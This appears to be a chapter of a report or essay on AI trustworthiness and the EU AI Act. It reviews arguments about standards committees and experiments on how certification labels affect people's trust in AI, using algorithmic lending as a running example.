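Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the EU conflates the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. The Act permits a high-risk system once its provider has reduced the risks to an acceptable level, and the EU then presents the system as trustworthy and expects the public to trust it. But providers, standards committees and regulators judge whether the risks are acceptable, while the people exposed to those risks decide whether to trust the system. Their trust also depends on their experience of the institutions that use AI. Laux and colleagues reviewed research on trust in public-sector AI and concluded that it is uncertain whether the EU can produce trust this way.

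In the loan example, a panel of experts might accept a 5% error rate because it is lower than the loan officers' rate. Someone in group B, where the error rate is 9%, could accept every figure in the panel's report and still object that she bears most of the risk while the lender gets most of the benefit. She is asking whether anyone was entitled to impose that risk on her, which is a different question from the one the panel answered.

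Expert judgement still has value alongside public opinion, because people may accept an algorithm whose dangers nobody has explained to them, and expert testing can protect them from it. But when experts find the risk acceptable, that doesn't show whether the people affected had a fair say, and a lender shouldn't present the finding as proof that those people ought to trust the algorithm.

### Trust as a relationship

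Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, go further and deny that meeting standards can make a system trustworthy. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy on which people become who they are through relationships with others. In their view, trust grows through long-term collaboration, honesty and the repair of relationships after something goes wrong, and audits alone can't produce it.

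One example is software that advises doctors on antibiotics. Patients, clinicians and pharmacists would help to decide what the software is for, which data it uses and what counts as success, such as fewer inappropriate prescriptions without longer delays in treatment. After its release, a committee representing all three groups would review its performance, and the developers could return to an earlier version if an update caused errors. In lending, people who had been refused loans could help to choose the fairness metric before the lender bought the algorithm.

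The proposal would give affected people a say while the product can still change. However, Amugongo and colleagues describe scenarios and don't test whether the method produces better systems or better-placed trust. Loan applicants may have little in common except the lender they applied to, so it isn't obvious who could speak for them. A community's leaders may also neglect its weaker members.

Denying that trustworthiness is a property also seems a mistake. Bernard Madoff found many victims of his investment fraud through long-standing social and religious ties. Their relationships with him were real, but he wasn't trustworthy, and an honest audit of his accounts would have helped them more than a closer relationship. A good relationship lets people raise problems, but they still need independent evidence about the system.

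Amugongo and colleagues are more persuasive about distrust, which they regard as a legitimate response to injustice rather than a failure that needs correcting. Robodebt supports their view. People who trusted the department's letter paid money they didn't owe, while many who distrusted it and appealed won their cases. Australians who are now wary of automated government letters are responding to evidence. The philosopher Meena Krishnamurthy, drawing on Martin Luther King, argued in 2015 that distrust can protect a democracy against tyranny.

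Someone who has suffered from a bad algorithm has reason to distrust it, but she may also refuse to use a good one that would have approved her loan. She might reasonably change her mind if she saw evidence that the new system differs in the respects that harmed her, such as having a human reviewer who regularly reverses decisions. A campaign to raise public trust in AI would not give her that evidence.

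### The case for standards committees

Without standards, the vendor's managers would usually decide in private how much risk applicants should bear. A committee at least has to write its decision down and deal with objections. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that any interested party in a member country can comment on a European draft during the public enquiry, even if they don't belong to the national standards body. EU governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard after it is published. Committees can also revise a standard when it works badly.

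Industry doesn't always get the standards it wants. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's own sources, large technology companies wanted the European committee to use ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, but the committee went through it line by line and departed from it where necessary. Civil society members also said they were improving the drafts.

Some critics would take disputed questions away from the committees. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Shaw argue that the Commission should oversee standards for politically contested digital products by issuing "common specifications", technical rules it adopts itself. Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, recommends in *Common Specifications* keeping these for exceptional cases and adding safeguards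 for openness and participation. The agency has a point, since rules written by officials aren't automatically more open to the public than those written by a committee.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standards. The proposal aims to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four, and it clarifies when the Commission can use common specifications (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). It also contains new requirements on transparency and inclusion (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). Speed and inclusion may conflict, because a charity with one part-time expert will struggle more than a multinational to meet shorter deadlines.

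It seems best to leave test methods to the committees and limits on harm to legislators, who answer to voters. Standards can then require much of what redress needs. A lending standard could require a lender to consult past applicants before adopting an algorithm, set a deadline for human review, use a reviewer who doesn't report to the manager who chose the algorithm, and publish how many people complained and how many decisions it reversed. If the lender repeatedly reversed decisions for the same reason, the standard could also require it to treat this as a fault in the system and recheck everyone the fault might have affected. A similar rule in Australia would have obliged the department to apply the tribunal's rulings to everyone affected, years before it stopped the scheme.

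## How people respond to certificates and labels

Few applicants will ever read a lending standard. If they see any sign of it at all, it will probably be a logo on the application form or a sentence saying that the lender holds a certificate. In some experiments such labels clearly raised trust, and in others they made almost no difference.

### What people say would raise their trust

People generally say they want assurance. For *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. About three quarters said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with safeguards such as accuracy monitoring, an independent ethics board or certification. The survey ran in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

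Investors give similar answers. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used an automated adviser called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. But their answers had no consequences for them, and they didn't have to choose between a certified adviser and a cheaper one.

### Experiments in which labels raised trust

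Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and sex. Each chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, which could be medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval. They rated the AI from 0 to 100, read about the Digital Trust Label, the Swiss consumer mark, and then rated the same AI again as if it had earned the label:

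| | Without label | With label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |

These effects are small to medium, between 0.27 and 0.51 standard deviations. Even with the label, people trusted AI less for high-stakes decisions than they trusted unlabelled AI for low-stakes ones.

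The design probably exaggerates the increase, because people who have just read about a label and then get the same question again can easily guess which answer the researchers are hoping for. The study had no control group that gave both ratings without reading about a label, so it can't show how much this mattered.

The label also left out accuracy figures. Of its 35 criteria, 20 concern security or data protection. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 other people, one of whom wanted the label to show how often the AI was right. Some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". A person who trusted the loan algorithm more after seeing this label had learned nothing about how often it wrongly refuses people. Eleven of the 12 interviewees suggested that the label's definition of security matched their own, but only two did for "fair user interaction".

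Comparing people who see a label with others who don't avoids the problem of repeated questions. This is how de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, designed three experiments. Participants in the first two imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. The third also included a system that recommended music. The table shows how much higher the ratings were with a label, on seven-point scales:

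| Experiment | People | Label | Trust in competence | Trust in goodwill and integrity | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232 | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2 | | Lists seven principles | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846 | Lists seven principles | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

The simple label's effect was about twice as large in the second experiment as in the first, although the label and the fictional system were the same. Both recruited people through social media and direct messages. The third experiment is the most reliable because it was much larger and its participants resembled the UK population in age, sex and ethnicity. Its effects are still substantial, at roughly 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations.

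The label raised trust in goodwill and integrity as well as competence, so people apparently read more into it than any certificate could support. One statement that participants rated was "MyJob cares about my well-being". Experts who check a recruitment system against a list of criteria might learn a good deal about its competence, but they can't discover that it cares about anyone.

In the third experiment, some participants rated a labelled system and then an unlabelled one. They rated the unlabelled system's competence 0.3 points lower than people who had seen no label did, and were less willing to use it. Labels could therefore harm small vendors that have good products but can't afford certification. This loss of trust would be deserved only if uncertified products were worse, and Edelman found the opposite for TRUSTe's privacy seal. The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory,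 because participants read that the second system "has not received a certification label", which vendors rarely advertise.

### Experiments in which labels made little difference

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally did not affect people's trust in AI systems, but did increase it among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This makes sense, because a seal from an unfamiliar certifier gives people little reason to change their minds. People who trust institutions may also be readier to trust technology.

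Participants in that study most wanted seals for verification, but they understood these seals least. If people responded to the strength of evidence, a formal proof that covers every possible input should raise their trust more than a certificate does.

Tausch and colleagues tested this with 520 people in Germany, who imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. (The paper's abstract gives the sum as €10,000, but participants saw €100,000.) The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four advisers. The first was a robo-adviser, an automated investment service, with no information about any checks. The second was the same robo-adviser with a certificate from TÜV, which Germans know well from car inspections. The third came with a formal proof that it worked correctly, and the fourth was a certified human.

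| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-adviser, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Robo-adviser, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Robo-adviser, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

People trusted the certified robo-adviser slightly less than the one with no information. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.31 to +0.11 points, so the certificate is unlikely to have raised trust by much.

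The investment results are less clear. People invested about €4,300 more on average with the verified robo-adviser than with the one they knew nothing about, but the amounts varied so widely that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −€3,000 to €12,000. Tausch and colleagues regard the higher median as a hint that verification affects behaviour even when it doesn't affect stated trust, but this remains a guess because they found no statistically significant difference.

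Verification made people feel they had a clearer idea of how the robo-adviser worked. They rated their understanding at 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for the robo-adviser with no information. The description contained very little about how the robo-adviser worked, so some of this understanding was probably an illusion.

The wording may explain why the certificate had so little effect. Participants read that certification of the robo-adviser, FinBot, "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", so it was reasonable to ignore the certificate.

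### When people can see results

The adviser's reported results had a very large effect on the same participants' trust. Tausch and colleagues told half of them that their adviser had gained 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. An investment of €50,000 would have grown to about €80,500 or shrunk to about €42,900. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss.

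Participants also read that the market was partly responsible for the result. One five-year return is weak evidence of an adviser's skill, especially if the market was rising. A proof that the robo-adviser respects its clients' attitude to risk is much stronger evidence about that property, but it made hardly any difference.

People who use a system repeatedly get better evidence about it than a certificate provides. OwnYourAI, an AI consultancy, summarizes a 2026 study, *Certified But Imperfect*, in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The researchers varied whether the system had a certificate and how reliable it was. Before using the system, people trusted it more and were less vigilant if it was certified. After they had used it, the certificate no longer affected trust directly, and reliability mattered most. An unreliable system disappointed people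 more if it was certified, and this disappointment reduced their trust.

According to OwnYourAI, the certificate also helped people use the unreliable system appropriately, because they followed its correct advice more often. But people who become more willing to follow any advice will also follow more of the correct advice, so the certificate helped only if they didn't follow more of the wrong advice too.

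People in lending learn slowly from experience. A loan officer may wait a year or more to find out whether a borrower defaults, and an applicant may only ever see one decision from that lender. A misleading certificate could therefore influence people for much longer in lending than it did in a short experiment.

### Choosing among good and bad systems

A lender buying software must choose among products, some of which may be bad. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied such choices in *When Life Gives You AI* by building a small version of Akerlof's market for lemons. They paid 330 people to make 30 decisions each: ten about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan and ten about whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth a small amount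 of real money, for every correct answer.

Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some people saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. The score was high for all the good systems and a third of the lemons, since a system can do well on a benchmark and badly in real use. It worked like a certifier that passes every good product and a third of the bad ones. The set of systems changed after each decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

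The second and third columns below show how often someone who always delegated would be right, first by picking at random and then by picking only systems with a high score. The last column shows how much people who saw the scores actually gained over those who didn't:

| Lemons among the ten systems | Right when picking at random | Right when using the scores | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
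|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Erlei and colleagues expected, based on earlier research, that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. When six of the systems were lemons, delegating was therefore worthwhile only with the scores. When nine were lemons, only one of the four high-scoring systems was good, and delegating was still worse than tossing a coin.

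The scores did not make people delegate more often, but those who delegated chose better systems. People also adjusted too little to the number of lemons. Across the groups with and without scores, they delegated about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons and 33% when there were nine. To earn as much as possible, a person of average skill would have delegated every decision when there were three lemons and none when there were nine.

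Another 30 people faced nine lemons and one good system, but also saw a rating of each system's data quality, which let them identify the good system with certainty. They got about three more answers right per ten decisions than people who saw only names. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though the good system was right 90% of the time. On average, they earned 147 fewer coins than if they had delegated every decision, equivalent to about five correct answers out of 30.

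Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may be overconfident, prefer to stay in control or still distrust AI even when they have full information. The number of low-quality systems in the market may also have discouraged the group with full information, and no group had full information in a better market. If the result holds more widely, people would underuse good systems even with a perfect certificate. Outside the laboratory, underusing them isn't always a mistake, because a loan officer, for example, may have to answer for a decision she delegated.

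Because prices and the share of lemons stayed fixed, the experiment tests how buyers cope with poor information, but not Akerlof's prediction that good sellers will leave the market.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways, so it isn't possible to single out one cause. The most likely one seems to be what participants read about the label. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, people read that a panel of experts had checked the system and that the label meant it met criteria for trustworthiness. They then rated how trustworthy the system was. Tausch and colleagues told people that a certificate did not ensure correct functioning, and the certificate had no clear effect. People in both studies may have believed what they read.

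Real certificates are closer to the second case, but an applicant who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 logo on a website won't see the certificate's disclaimer about products.

The issuer's reputation probably matters too, as Wischnewski and colleagues found, but it doesn't explain this contrast. The labels that worked in de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment came from an unnamed foundation, while TÜV is famous.

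Tausch and colleagues also mention a tipping point, above which a seal can't raise trust further. This idea fits the Swiss survey, where people started with less trust in high-stakes uses and the label raised it more. But in the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, the label had about the same effect at low and high stakes. Trust in the robo-adviser also started near the middle of the scale, so it had room to rise.

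Most of the experiments measured attitudes or hypothetical choices. The lemons market experiment is an exception, because people's choices affected what they earned. The information changed which system they used but not how often they used one. A label might similarly help a lender choose between two vendors without making it more willing to buy an algorithm at all.

### Whether trust moves in the right direction

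The systems that de Almeida and colleagues described were fictional, so they had no real quality for people's trust to match. The same is true of the scenarios in the Swiss survey, and of the robo-adviser before participants learned its results. These studies therefore measure how persuasive a label is, not whether it makes trust better calibrated. A rise of nine points is good only if the system deserves its label.

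Whether a persuasive label improves calibration depends on how well the certifier distinguishes trustworthy products from untrustworthy ones. Suppose any label raises trust by nine points, roughly the increase in the Swiss survey at high stakes, and a certifier passes 95% of trustworthy products. If it passes only 5% of untrustworthy products, the labels raise average trust in trustworthy products by about 8 points more than in untrustworthy ones. If it passes 50% of the untrustworthy products, that gap is about 4 points. If it passes 90%, the gap is less than half a point, although average trust has risen by more than 8 points for both kinds of product. A company that surveyed its customers would find that its label raised trust in all three cases.

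Adding detail to a label may not help people judge a system. In the second experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, a label that listed seven principles raised trust in competence by about half a point more than the simple label. The list added claims but no test results to support them. The accuracy scores in the lemons market were more useful, even though some were misleading, because they differed between systems.

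A label can also raise expectations about things it doesn't cover. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal covered business and security practices but led consumers to expect better products.

A better experiment would use systems of known quality and sometimes give the label to the wrong ones. The lemons market and bacteria studies came closest, because a lemon could have a high accuracy score in the first and a certified system could be unreliable in the second. But both involved people who use AI, whereas a loan applicant doesn't use or choose the lender's algorithm. Asking applicants whether they would be willing to use it reveals little about what they would do if they were refused a loan.

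To test whether a certification label helps loan applicants, researchers could measure whether it changes how often they challenge mistakes. They could give volunteers invented loan applications and refusal letters, put a certification logo on half of the letters, and base some of the refusals on an obvious error, such as a missed payment that never happened. If people who saw the logo challenged fewer of the mistaken refusals, the label would have harmed them by making them trust decisions they should have questioned.
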